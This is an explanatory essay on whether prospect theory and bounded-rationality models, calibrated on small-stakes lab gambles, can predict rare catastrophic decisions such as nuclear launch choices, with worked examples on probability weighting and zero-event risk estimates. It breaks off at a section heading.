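# Behavioural decision models when a single error is catastrophic and irreversible

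## What do behavioural models of choice claim, and where were they measured?

Behavioural models of choice describe how people actually choose between uncertain options, including how they depart from perfectly consistent reasoning. Economists and psychologists built them over the second half of the twentieth century, largely from experiments in which volunteers chose between gambles for modest sums. The best known is prospect theory, which describes how people distort amounts of money and probabilities when they weigh a risk. An older line of work, on bounded rationality, starts from the limits on people's time, information and ability to compute.

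Researchers now apply these models to insurance, investment, public policy and political conflict. Some decisions in these fields are unusual because one wrong choice could cause an irreversible disaster. Whether the models still predict behaviour in those cases depends on what they claim and on the range of choices over which researchers have tested those claims.

### From expected utility to prospect theory

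Expected utility is the older rule and the benchmark for later models. It assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad that outcome is for the person choosing. For each option, the utility of every possible outcome is multiplied by its probability and the results are added up, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Since Daniel Bernoulli's work in the eighteenth century, economists have usually assumed that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Such a person dislikes risk, because losing $1,000 takes away more utility than winning $1,000 would add.

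*Prospect theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) argued that this rule fails to describe how people behave, and proposed a replacement. In its model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present position, and pay little attention to total wealth. In one question, participants imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a sure further 500 and an even chance of a further 1,000. In another, they imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both questions offer the same final positions, so someone who cares only about final wealth would answer them the same way. People tend to take the sure 500 when the choice is worded as gains and to gamble when it is worded as losses.

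Prospect theory adds two claims. The first, loss aversion, is that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. The second, probability weighting, is that when deciding, people give too much weight to small stated probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave these claims the formulas that many researchers still use. The value of a gain or loss x is

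v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses,

and the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with a separate parameter δ in place of γ when the outcome is a loss. The median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents, 2.25 for the loss-aversion coefficient λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. An exponent below 1 means that the second hundred dollars lost hurts less than the first hundred. With δ at 0.69, a 1% chance of a loss carries a weight of about 4%, and a 50% chance a weight of about 45%. The 1992 version applies the weighting function to ranked outcomes, so that it never predicts the choice of an option that is plainly worse. For a gamble with one possible loss and otherwise nothing, the weight is simply w(p).

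A small insurance problem shows how the parts work together. Someone faces a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and can remove the risk for $10, the fair price (1% of $1,000). Paying has a value of −2.25 × 10^0.88, or about −17. Running the risk has a value of 0.04 × (−2.25 × 1,000^0.88), or about −39. The model therefore predicts that the person will buy insurance at any premium up to about $25.50.

Expected utility also predicts a purchase at $10, but by a narrow margin. A person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, a common textbook assumption, would pay at most $10.10. The larger figure from prospect theory comes entirely from the weighting function. The exponent reduces the appeal of insurance, because it makes a $1,000 loss only about 58 times as bad as a $10 loss instead of 100 times. Loss aversion has no effect here because both options contain only losses, so the factor of 2.25 multiplies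 both and cancels out. It matters when a choice mixes gains with losses, as when a firm weighs a likely profit against a small chance of ruin.

### The people, the sums and the probabilities

The 1992 estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford who had no special training in decision theory. Each attended three one-hour sessions and received $25 regardless of their choices. A computer displayed a gamble beside a list of sure amounts, and the student marked a preference between the gamble and each amount. A finer list then narrowed the answer to a cash equivalent, the sure amount the student found as good as the gamble. Outcomes went up to $400, and probabilities ranged from 1% to 99%. In separate problems on loss aversion, the largest loss in a 50-50 bet was $150, and the median student wanted a possible gain of $280 before accepting it.

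Very little of this concerned rare losses. The students valued a 1% chance of losing $200 at a median of −$3 and a 1% chance of losing $400 at −$14. The fitted formulas give about −$5 and −$10, which is a rough match. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good approximation only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and even the insurance example above lies outside that range.

The 1979 questions involved smaller probabilities, but the money was imaginary. Ruggeri (2020), who led a large replication of that study, reports that between 64 and 141 students and faculty members in Israel, Sweden and the United States answered each question. The smallest probability was 0.1%, and the largest loss was 6,000 Israeli pounds, about two months' income for a median household.

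Tversky and Kahneman defended the use of small or hypothetical payments by citing experiments in which real money made little difference. Their strongest case was a study by Kachelmeier and Shehata in Beijing, where students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. On average, those students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. None of the bets involved losses, so the study supports the overweighting of small chances at high stakes only for gains.

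Data from real insurance markets do not greatly widen the range of probabilities and stakes. *Probability weighting and insurance demand in a unified framework* (Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin, 2022) illustrates its theory with estimates from American households' choices of car and home insurance. In those data, average claim probabilities ranged from 2.1% to 8.4%, and the choice of deductible put roughly $1,000 at stake.

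### Replications and newer estimates

Within this range the main patterns have held up well. Ruggeri and colleagues gave 17 of the original 20 items to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, with the sums adjusted to local incomes. In the pooled data, 16 of the 17 items matched the original result, one of them because neither study found a clear preference, and 12 of the 13 contrasts between items replicated. But 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979. Prospect theory could explain 91% of the choices, but expected utility could also explain nearly half of those, leaving 47% of all choices that only prospect theory explains.

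One of the least robust findings in the set bears directly on rare losses and comes from a pair of items. In the first, people chose between a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 and a sure gain of 5. In the second, the item most like insurance against an unlikely loss, they chose between a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 and a sure loss of 5. Prospect theory predicts that people take the gamble in the first and the sure loss in the second. Ruggeri found a significant contrast in the predicted direction in only 63% of the countries, while ten of the other contrasts replicated in every country.

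Later research has changed the estimated parameters more than the patterns of choice. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. Its averages imply exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, which means considerably more curvature than the 1992 estimate of 0.88. Sensitivity to probability averaged 0.68, where 1 would mean no distortion. With these averages and the paper's baseline weighting function, the break-even premium in the insurance example falls from about $25.50 to about $11. That is still a dollar above the fair price, so the model still predicts that people will buy insurance at the fair price.

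The estimates behind these averages also vary widely between studies. The study features that Imai and colleagues recorded explained about half of the variation in curvature but only about a fifth in probability weighting. The best single predictor was the method of asking. Choices between two options, lists of sure amounts and stated prices yield different parameters. Four-fifths of the estimates came from university subjects. The competing weighting functions agree closely over most of the scale and diverge only at extreme probabilities, which Imai and colleagues describe as "rarely included in experiments for practical reasons."

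That analysis leaves out loss aversion. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) examined 607 estimates of it from 150 articles and reported a mean of 1.955, not far below the original estimate of 2.25. The mean may partly reflect who took part. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) report three surveys with real incentives and representative samples of the American population, 3,000 people in all. About half of the respondents were willing to accept gambles with a possible loss and a negative expected value, whereas earlier studies, mostly of students, had classed 70% to 90% of participants as loss averse.

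The description of a choice can change the weight people give to probabilities, even when the sums and probabilities stay the same. In *Exaggerated Risk*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2009) gave 60 students at the University of Warwick choices over £50 to £400. Some chose between a sure loss and a gamble, and others decided whether to insure luggage of the same value against the same probability of loss. As the probability of loss rose, the share of cautious choices fell from 90% to 17% for the gambles but only from 100% to 60% for the luggage. The luggage choices needed a different weighting function. Parameters estimated on gambles may therefore be a poor guide to precautions, which are the choices that matter when a disaster is possible.

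### Bounded rationality and error

Prospect theory assumes that people distort the inputs and then pick the option with the highest value. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon doubted that people look for the highest-valued option at all, because they rarely know every option or consequence and finding out takes time. He proposed that a person sets a level that counts as good enough, looks at options one after another, and stops at the first that reaches it. The level rises if acceptable options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find. Simon later called this satisficing. A house seller who takes the first offer above a chosen price is satisficing, and may well miss a better offer the following week.

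Limits of this kind also produce plain mistakes, which modellers represent in two standard ways. In logit choice, a person chooses better options more often than worse ones, so errors that cause large losses are rarer than errors that cause small ones. A tremble is an error that a person makes with a small fixed probability, however large the loss. The difference between the two hardly matters when the stakes are a few dollars, but it becomes large when one possible error is a disaster.

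Responses in the founding experiments contained considerable error. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six of their gambles in a later session, the correlation between the students' two sets of cash equivalents averaged only 0.55. Consensus estimates exist for curvature and weighting but not for error, because too few papers report their error terms in enough detail, as Imai and colleagues note.

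Some recent work attributes probability weighting itself to limited thinking. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Oprea (2024), who removed all risk from the options, kept them just as complicated, and found the same insensitivity. They also cite Oprea and Vieider (2024), who found that the distortion disappeared once participants saw sample draws from gambles whose odds they already knew. If that is right, the weights reflect how hard a problem is to take in and could change when a person has weeks to study a decision and a staff to help, whereas weights that express a stable taste should change little. The dispute is unresolved, and it strongly affects whether weights estimated from a student's quick answers can describe a cabinet or a board.

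### Catastrophic decisions

A catastrophic decision is a choice in which a single departure from the safe course could cause an extreme loss that no later choice can repair. The probability of that loss is small or unknown, and the loss falls on other people as well as on the person who decides. A government deciding whether to fire nuclear weapons on a warning of attack faces such a choice, and a company considering whether to release a very powerful AI system might too.

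The experiments behind the 1992 parameters had none of these features. The losses were hypothetical and were no larger than $400. A computer displayed every probability as an exact number. Each choice was one of many, so a careless answer had no lasting effect, and the results affected no one else.

Fitting a model to choices like these is calibration, and using the fitted model outside their range is extrapolation. The formulas still return a value there, for example for a billion-dollar loss at odds of one in a million. But Tversky and Kahneman themselves warned that "very small probabilities can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether." Someone who overweights the chance of disaster would give up a great deal to avoid it, while someone who neglects the chance would give up nothing. Anyone who extrapolates needs evidence about which of these to expect, and a reason to think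 that a pattern found across many people and gambles will hold for one person making one choice.

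## Why might a model that is right on average fail for one fateful decision?

Scholars of nuclear strategy have argued over whether patterns found across many people can help predict a single choice by one leader. From the first decades of the nuclear age, much thinking about deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening retaliation) relied on models of rational actors. When behavioural economics became popular, some scholars hoped to use it to correct these models, as economists had corrected theirs.

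Harrington and Downer argue in *Homo Atomicus*, a chapter of *Behavioral Economics and Nuclear Weapons* (edited by Harrington and Knopf, 2019), that correcting models for human bias works much less well for nuclear strategy than for economics. Economists could correct their models, they say, because human errors tend to go in the same direction. If errors were random, knowing about them would not improve a forecast. But a shared bias shifts a group's behaviour in a known direction, so economists can add it to the model and keep predicting.

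Whether a strategist can do the same depends on the justification for assuming rationality in the model. Harrington and Downer identify four such justifications and ask, for each, whether it holds in nuclear strategy and whether findings about bias would improve a model that relies on it.

### Four reasons for assuming a rational actor

Some models are meant to show what a person ought to do rather than describe what people actually do. Economists have used the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, to help design auctions. Much of deterrence theory had a similar purpose, since Cold War governments wanted guidance on how to avoid disaster without giving way. People's mistakes in solving a problem do not usually change its correct answer. According to Harrington and Downer, findings about bias add little to such models, because the guidance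 is meant to help people avoid biased choices.

Other models describe behaviour only in special circumstances. People who are careless elsewhere may act rationally when they have strong incentives, information and expert advice, and when everyone understands what a rational choice would be. Large business deals arguably meet these conditions, and nuclear decisions seem to meet them even better. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz asked how leaders could miscalculate when the destructive force of nuclear weapons was so obvious. Harrington and Downer infer that unthinking errors are unlikely in such decisions, so psychologists would have little to correct.

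Rational models can be justified by selection, which does not require anyone to think carefully. Markets tend to remove firms that make bad decisions, so the surviving firms behave roughly as a rational model predicts. Biologists use the same reasoning to model the behaviour of fish without supposing that fish calculate. This justification cannot work for nuclear strategy, because the process that removes bad decision-makers would be nuclear war. Even if it did work, findings about bias would not help, because selection operates on results, whatever mental process produced them. Harrington and Downer acknowledge Joseph Nye's argument that American–Soviet relations became more stable as each side learned from the other, but reply that rational theories of strategy assume actors who make the right decisions from the start.

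The last justification concerns average behaviour, and it has two versions. In one, the rational choice is simply the most common. Offered two cars that differ only in price, most buyers take the cheaper one, though somebody will buy the more expensive one from a friend. In the other version, individual errors cancel out. Visitors to a country fair who guess the weight of an ox guess too high or too low, but the mean of their guesses is usually close to the true weight. Behavioural economics has been most useful to models of this kind, because a shared bias shifts the average by a measurable amount. Designers of retirement schemes and gambling machines have used such measurements. But a model of averages treats individual choices as noise, and a nuclear strategist cannot do that when a single decision by a president or a mid-level officer could start a war.

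No justification both fits nuclear strategy and leaves much for findings about bias to correct. The justifications based on advice and special circumstances fit nuclear strategy but leave little to correct. The one based on average behaviour can be corrected by such findings but does not fit nuclear strategy, and the one based on selection meets neither condition. Harrington and Downer conclude that strategists should have little use for cognitive psychology in their models, and might even gain more from "doubling down on their rationality assumptions."

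They concede, however, that psychologists might show where people most need guidance, and that other branches of psychology might help where game theory is a poor tool, as with terrorist groups. The other half of the chapter makes a separate objection, that findings about individual minds do not transfer easily to states.

### Useful insights but no predictive model

*Real-World Nuclear Decision Making* (Knopf, Harrington and Pomper, 2016) had earlier reached a milder conclusion. The report summarises a workshop at which Harrington and Downer presented a "red team" paper, a deliberate critique of the behavioural approach. They put the objection in terms of probability. Experiments show what most participants do, but some participants in every experiment choose differently, so the results cannot settle whether a particular leader will be deterred. They allowed that behavioural economics might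 help to assess the probabilities.

Knopf and colleagues found some useful insights in behavioural economics but concluded that it "does not yet provide a coherent and predictive model" for designing strategy. Specialists disagreed about which predictions were well supported, and almost every prediction had exceptions.

Participants disagreed about prospect theory, which predicts that people take more risks when they face losses. One participant noted that fear makes people more cautious, so a leader who fears a loss could take either more risks or fewer. Another observed that nobody can apply the theory without knowing the leader's reference point.

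The insights that survived are more like questions to ask about an opponent. A government that looks aggressive may believe it is avoiding a loss. A threat is more likely to work if it frightens its target than if it angers it, because anger may provoke the attack the threat was meant to prevent. Longer time horizons allow more deliberation and reduce the risk of a rash decision. None of these insights yields a forecast, but each could change how a government words a threat or how long it allows for a reply. The report also warns against relying on models that assume states will choose rationally, which is hard to reconcile with its later advice to double down.

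### Do high stakes and careful thought remove bias?

The judgement about special circumstances is partly factual. If people still make systematic errors when the stakes are high, findings about bias could improve a justification that does fit nuclear strategy, and this would considerably weaken the conclusion of *Homo Atomicus*.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested the effect of stakes on 1,236 university students in Nairobi. The students first answered questions without payment, then worked on a different type of problem for a randomly assigned bonus of $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus exceeded a typical participant's monthly income. The problems covered four well-known errors, and each had an objectively correct answer.

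Students working for the large bonus took about 40% longer, so they were evidently trying harder, but they hardly did better. Performance improved by a statistically significant amount in only one of six tasks, which used questions whose tempting first answers were wrong. Even with the large bonus, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%. A group of 68 researchers and students of experimental economics had expected the large bonus to improve performance by about 25% over the small one.

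Base-rate neglect, one of the four errors, could also lead an officer to misjudge a warning of nuclear attack. In one problem, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of having cancer, because healthy women far outnumber those with cancer. People commonly give a much higher figure. The officer's problem has the same form, since real attacks are extremely rare and sensors sometimes fail. An officer who neglected that rarity would think the warning much more credible than it is.

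The experiment does not refute the argument from special circumstances, because it varied only the incentive. The students worked on unfamiliar problems without advisers or prepared procedures, and they could win money but not lose it. Enke and colleagues also cite experiments in which higher stakes did change behaviour. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. As the sums grow large, behaviour moves towards what a selfish, rational player would do. High stakes may therefore change what people will accept more readily than they correct mistakes in reasoning.

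If something special about nuclear decision-making protects against bias, it would have to be mainly expertise and preparation. A government has plenty of both when it spends months on its strategy, but less when an alarm sounds. Harrington and Downer themselves suggest in a note that biases might be more common in the parts of a bureaucracy that must respond quickly.

### Rational-actor models face the same difficulty

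A single choice that departs from the safe course does the same harm whichever model failed to predict it. Knopf and colleagues argue against rational-actor models on the grounds that economists can ignore individual acts of irrationality but deterrence theorists cannot, because even one failure of deterrence would be too harmful. The summary of *Behavioral Economics and Nuclear Weapons* by CISAC, the Stanford security research centre, extends the warning to deviations from the predictions of "any model."

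When a single error is catastrophic, a rational-actor model that describes behaviour in special circumstances must be right every time. Even a model that only gives advice usually relies on a prediction, because good advice to one side depends on what the other side will do, and the other side may be biased.

In a made-up case, a government is considering a threat that gains it 1 unit if the opponent backs down and loses it 1,000 units if the opponent fights. The threat is a good idea if the opponent is certain to back down. If the opponent instead fights with probability p, the expected result is (1 − p) − 1,000p, which is positive only when p is below about 0.1%. Against an opponent who fights once in 500 such confrontations, the expected result is negative. The optimal strategy therefore depends on how often real people depart from the rational choice, which psychologists study. Harrington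 and Downer's claim that bias leaves the correct answer unchanged holds better for a person facing a fixed problem than for two governments facing each other.

### The probability of at least one deviation

A strategist who cannot predict a particular choice may still be able to estimate roughly how likely a deviation is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those that preceded the *Challenger* shuttle disaster, points out that the shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either. When decision-makers cannot avoid a choice, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities.

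Suppose that each decision carries the same probability p of a deviation and that the decisions are independent. The chance that one decision is safe is 1 − p, and the chance that all of N decisions are safe is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one deviation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If someone has a 1% chance of making the catastrophic choice at each of 200 independent decisions, the chance that they make it at least once is about 87%. That chance passes one half at the 69th decision. Yet a model that always predicted the safe choice would be right about 99% of the time, an excellent score by the usual standards of social science.

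The formula also shows that a probability can be useful even if it doesn't predict any single choice. Halving the rate of deviation from 1% to 0.5% lowers the chance of at least one in 200 decisions from 87% to 63%. Cutting it to 0.1% lowers the chance to 18%. A government could compare two warning procedures this way without knowing which officer would err, or when. If research on bias helps to reduce p, it has practical value even for decisions where a single error would be catastrophic. *Homo Atomicus* gives good reasons not to treat single decisions as noise, but those reasons do not rule out this use of psychology.

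Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same formula to a group in which any member can launch a project alone. Each member wants the common good but judges the project's value with some random error. In one of their examples, the project is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single member would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, but with four members, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about one half.

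Judgments in this example are as likely to be too low as too high, so the average judgment of a larger group tends to be closer to the truth. But the highest judgment determines what happens, and it tends to be further above the truth in a larger group. At the country fair, by contrast, a wildly wrong guess about the ox has little effect on the mean.

Real decisions may not be independent, and people may differ in their probability p of deviating. Suppose one leader in a hundred always deviates and the other ninety-nine never do. The average rate is still 1%, but if a single leader, picked at random, makes all 200 decisions, the chance of at least one deviation is 1% instead of 87%. Researchers would have to observe the same people repeatedly to distinguish the two cases, because pooled data from one choice per person would look the same in both.

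### What a good fit and a clean record leave open

Researchers usually calibrate a model to match as many observed choices as possible, so common behaviour largely determines its parameters and rare deviations barely affect the fit. If the true rate of deviation is 0.1%, a sample of 100 decisions has a 90% chance of containing none, and a model that rules deviations out will usually look as good as one that allows for them. Even a model with a strong average result can leave some choices unexplained, as prospect theory did with about one in eleven in the replication led by Ruggeri. Those choices matter little when the gambles are small, but would matter enormously if even a few were catastrophic.

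A long record without a deviation is better evidence, but it cannot show that the rate of deviation is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a calculation to surgeons who had never had a particular complication. If an event has not occurred in n independent cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This limit is the probability p at which n cases without the event would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

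After 3,000 decisions without a deviation, the upper limit on the deviation rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, the next 200 decisions would have an 18% chance of including at least one deviation. Lowering that chance to 1%, again assuming the upper limit, would require about 60,000 decisions without a deviation. The recorded decisions would also have to resemble future ones, so even 60,000 routine choices would be of little use for predicting behaviour in a first crisis.

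The rule's upper limit can be much higher than the best estimate of the risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety practice, notes that the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than its true one. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give the example of a new contrast agent used by radiologists, with no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. When they included a reasonable prior judgment based on the old agent, they estimated the next patient's risk at 0.022%.

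Prior assumptions matter most when the record contains no events. From the same 3,000 clean decisions, a prior that treats every value of p as equally likely gives about a 6% chance of at least one deviation in the next 200, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to be neutral, gives about 3%.

Using the upper limit to be cautious can also make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper limit for the false-positive rate gave her about a 2% chance of having the disorder. Winkler and colleagues used a best estimate of that rate and put her chance at about 5%. Similarly, if a missile-warning system had never raised a false alarm, overestimating its false-alarm rate would make a genuine attack seem less likely once the alarm sounded.

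A model can of course produce a much smaller probability than any record of observed decisions could support. Such a figure is only as good as the model, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument behind the estimate, they separate the total probability into two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

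Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is flawed. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

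Behavioural models are much more likely to be inapplicable when used outside the range of their data, and this possibility can outweigh a very small predicted probability. Suppose a model gives a deviation a one in 100,000 chance, but there is a 10% chance that the model does not apply to such decisions, in which case the true rate would be 2%. The overall probability is about 0.2%, two hundred times the model's figure. If the model had given 1%, the same doubt would have raised the total only to 1.1%. Moderate probabilities can therefore change little when there is some doubt about the model, but when the model gives a very small probability, the overall figure depends mostly on how much one trusts the model. A second, independent line of evidence helps, because both would have to be wrong at once.

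## What does prospect theory predict for a ruinous loss with a tiny probability?

Prospect theory gives no single answer for a ruinous loss with a one-in-a-million chance, because Kahneman and Tversky (1979) thought people might either overweight such an event or ignore it. They thought people simplify a gamble before evaluating it and may drop outcomes that seem too unlikely to matter. But there is a limit to how little weight people can give to an outcome they are still considering, so a very unlikely one that isn't dropped may be overweighted. Their graph of the weights therefore jumps at both ends of the probability scale, as al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010) point out in *Probability Weighting Functions*.

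The value curve normally flattens as losses grow, but Kahneman and Tversky suggested in their 1979 paper that a person's aversion might rise sharply near a loss that would force them to sell their house and move to a worse neighbourhood. Large losses often change how people live, so the curve could become steeper where the standard formula makes it flatter.

The 1992 version needed a continuous weighting function, so it dropped the editing stage and the jumps. Tversky and Kahneman still wrote that the theory predicts caution about unlikely losses only "provided the outcomes are not extreme." They also doubted that the formulas were accurate in detail, and cited evidence that people distort probabilities more when the possible outcomes are far apart, as a small precaution and a disaster are.

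### Three formulas at one in a million

A modeller can extrapolate anyway, and the result depends heavily on the formula. One candidate is the 1992 function with its estimate for losses, 0.69. Another comes from Drazen Prelec (1998), whose function in its simplest form is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a).

A third weighting function is a straight line, w(p) = 0.031 + 0.9p, except that it drops to zero when the event is impossible, so it resembles the 1979 graph. With these constants, and an exponent of 0.767 in Prelec's function, all three functions give a 1% probability the same weight.

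| Probability of loss | 1992 formula | Prelec | Line with a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| One in a million | 0.00007 | 0.0006 | 0.03 |

For a 1% chance of losing $1,000, all three weighting functions predict that a person will pay up to about $26 for insurance. For a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million, the fair price is $1. With the 1992 value function, the most a person would pay is about $20 under the 1992 weights, $200 under Prelec's and $19,300 under the line. Someone who discards the event in the editing phase would pay nothing.

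Ordinary data only partly distinguish these formulas. The line gives noticeably lower weights at 5% and 10%, and enough observations there would count against it. *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie* (Stott, 2006) fitted 256 variants of the theory to experimental data, and the best one used Prelec's function. But the data are noisy at the small probabilities that matter here. The two median prices that Tversky and Kahneman's students gave for a 1% chance of loss imply weights of about 0.025 and 0.052.

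Even perfect data on probabilities of 1% or more would not settle how to weight smaller ones. A modeller could keep the 1992 formula down to 1% and then either hold the weight at 0.04 for every smaller probability or let it fall to zero at one in 10,000. Both versions would fit every choice at 1% or above exactly as well as the original formula. The 1979 item with a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 helps very little, because any weight above about 0.0023 predicts that people prefer the sure loss of 5, and all three formulas give a higher weight than that. Only data on how people respond to much rarer losses can distinguish the formulas.

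### Weights that shrink too slowly

Under both the 1992 function and Prelec's (with an exponent below 1), the weight given to a disaster approaches zero much more slowly than its probability does. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami show that the ratio of weight to probability, w(p)/p, grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Under the 1992 formula, the weight is about 4 times the probability at 1%, 72 times at one in a million and over 600 times at one in a billion.

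The effect on insurance is easiest to see by comparing risks with the same expected loss. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million both have an expected loss of $10. According to the 1992 formulas, a person would pay up to $25.50 to remove the first risk and almost $200 to remove the second. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami's earlier paper, *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (2009), shows that standard probability weighting functions would lead people to insure fully against any sufficiently unlikely loss, even with fixed costs and a premium above the expected loss.

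Jaspersen and colleagues obtain a related result without choosing a formula. They measure how far a weight exceeds the probability, as a fraction of that probability:

(w(p) − p) / p.

Typical weighting functions give smaller probabilities proportionally more extra weight, at least for probabilities up to 75%. Under mild conditions, people who weight probabilities this way should want more insurance against rare, severe losses than against frequent, mild ones. Expected utility theory makes the same prediction without such weights, but several studies of actual demand have found the reverse.

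The value function also affects how strongly the 1992 formulas favour insurance against rare disasters. Imai and colleagues found an average exponent for losses of 0.71, compared with 0.88 in the 1992 formulas. With 0.71 and the same weights, the two maximum premiums become about $11 and $15, which are much closer together than with 0.88.

### Composite prospect theory

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami believe that many people ignore extremely unlikely events. One of their examples is running red lights. They report a calculation by Avner Bar-Ilan, based on Israeli data, that a driver gains at most about a minute by doing so. The risk of a fatal injury alone should deter a risk-neutral driver who counts death as a loss of just 69.4 days. The example isn't conclusive, because drivers may think they can see that the road is clear, or may overestimate their skill.

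To allow for such neglect, al-Nowaihi and Dhami proposed a new model in *Composite Prospect Theory* (2010). It combines the editing of the 1979 theory with the 1992 method of weighting. The model uses Prelec's function in its fuller form,

w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a),

where the exponent a determines what happens near zero. If a is below 1, people overweight tiny probabilities without limit. If a is above 1, the weight falls to zero faster than the probability does, so people come close to ignoring the event. A single curve with a above 1 would wrongly predict that people also underweight moderately small probabilities, such as 5%. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami therefore join three curves, with a above 1 at each end of the scale and below 1 in the middle.

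The composite function can describe both neglect and overweighting, but the modeller has to choose where one curve ends and the next begins. Suppose the middle curve is Prelec's function with an exponent of 0.767, and the curve for the lowest probabilities has an exponent of 2. If the curves meet at one in 1,000, a one-in-a-million event gets a weight of about one forty-fifth of its true probability. If they meet at one in 10,000, the same event gets a weight of more than four times its true probability. Data on probabilities above 0.1% do not favour either version.

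The join may also fall at different probabilities for different people and situations. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami mention evidence that some people attend mostly to the probability of a loss and ignore the loss if that probability is below a threshold, while others attend mostly to the size of the loss. The average of the two groups' weights may therefore not describe anyone in either group. Kusev and colleagues found that weights also depend on how easily people can recall similar events, so a recent disaster might change the prediction even if the stated odds stay the same.

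Composite prospect theory removes a serious mathematical problem with the 1992 formulas, which can give a gamble infinite value. In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each extra toss. Under the 1992 formulas, each doubling multiplies the value of the prize by about 1.84, while halving its probability eventually divides its weight by only about 1.53. The terms grow forever, so the game has infinite value. The same happens with losses, where halving the probability divides the weight by about 1.61. A danger that doubles in size whenever its probability halves would be infinitely bad, and a person would pay any price to avoid it. The composite function avoids this because its weights eventually shrink fast enough.

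### The value of losing everything

The 1992 value function has no point that represents ruin. Tversky and Kahneman used a power function because, in their data, multiplying the sums in a gamble multiplied its cash equivalent by roughly the same factor. If that rule is extended to losses of any size, losing a fortune differs from losing a banknote only in scale. A loss a million times larger is only about 190,000 times as bad with an exponent of 0.88, and about 18,000 times as bad with 0.71.

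Because each further dollar lost hurts less, the theory predicts that people will take risks to avoid a sure loss, except when the chance of the larger loss is small. Suppose someone with $1 million must either give up $500,000 or toss a coin for the whole amount. With a weight of 0.45 on the 50% chance, they will toss the coin if losing everything is less than about 2.2 times as bad as losing half. The power function makes it 1.84 times as bad, so the theory predicts the toss. It would also predict the toss if the sums were $50 and $100.

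If losing everything means losing a home or a business, it could easily be more than 2.2 times as bad as losing half. The prediction would then reverse, and the person would accept the sure loss. The 1979 remark about selling a house allows for this, but the standard formula does not, and the theory doesn't specify where the curve steepens. A different reference point can also reverse the prediction. If the person already regards half the money as gone, the coin toss becomes an even chance of winning or losing $500,000, and loss aversion makes them refuse.

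Expected utility also has a problem near zero wealth. A person with $1 million and logarithmic utility would pay about $14 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing all but one dollar. If the last dollar were also at risk, the same person would pay almost the entire $1 million, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. The prediction therefore depends on an assumption about a single dollar, which no ordinary choice could test.

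Neither formula distinguishes permanent losses from recoverable ones. A $10 million loss enters the calculation the same way whether the firm can earn it back next year or has to close. Modellers can make the permanent loss larger, or add later periods in which the firm has fewer options, but they have to choose the size of the adjustment themselves. A one-period calculation also leaves out the value of waiting for more information before taking an irreversible action. Extinction is even harder to represent, because nobody would be left with a reference point from which to judge further gains or losses.

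### Rabin's calibration theorem

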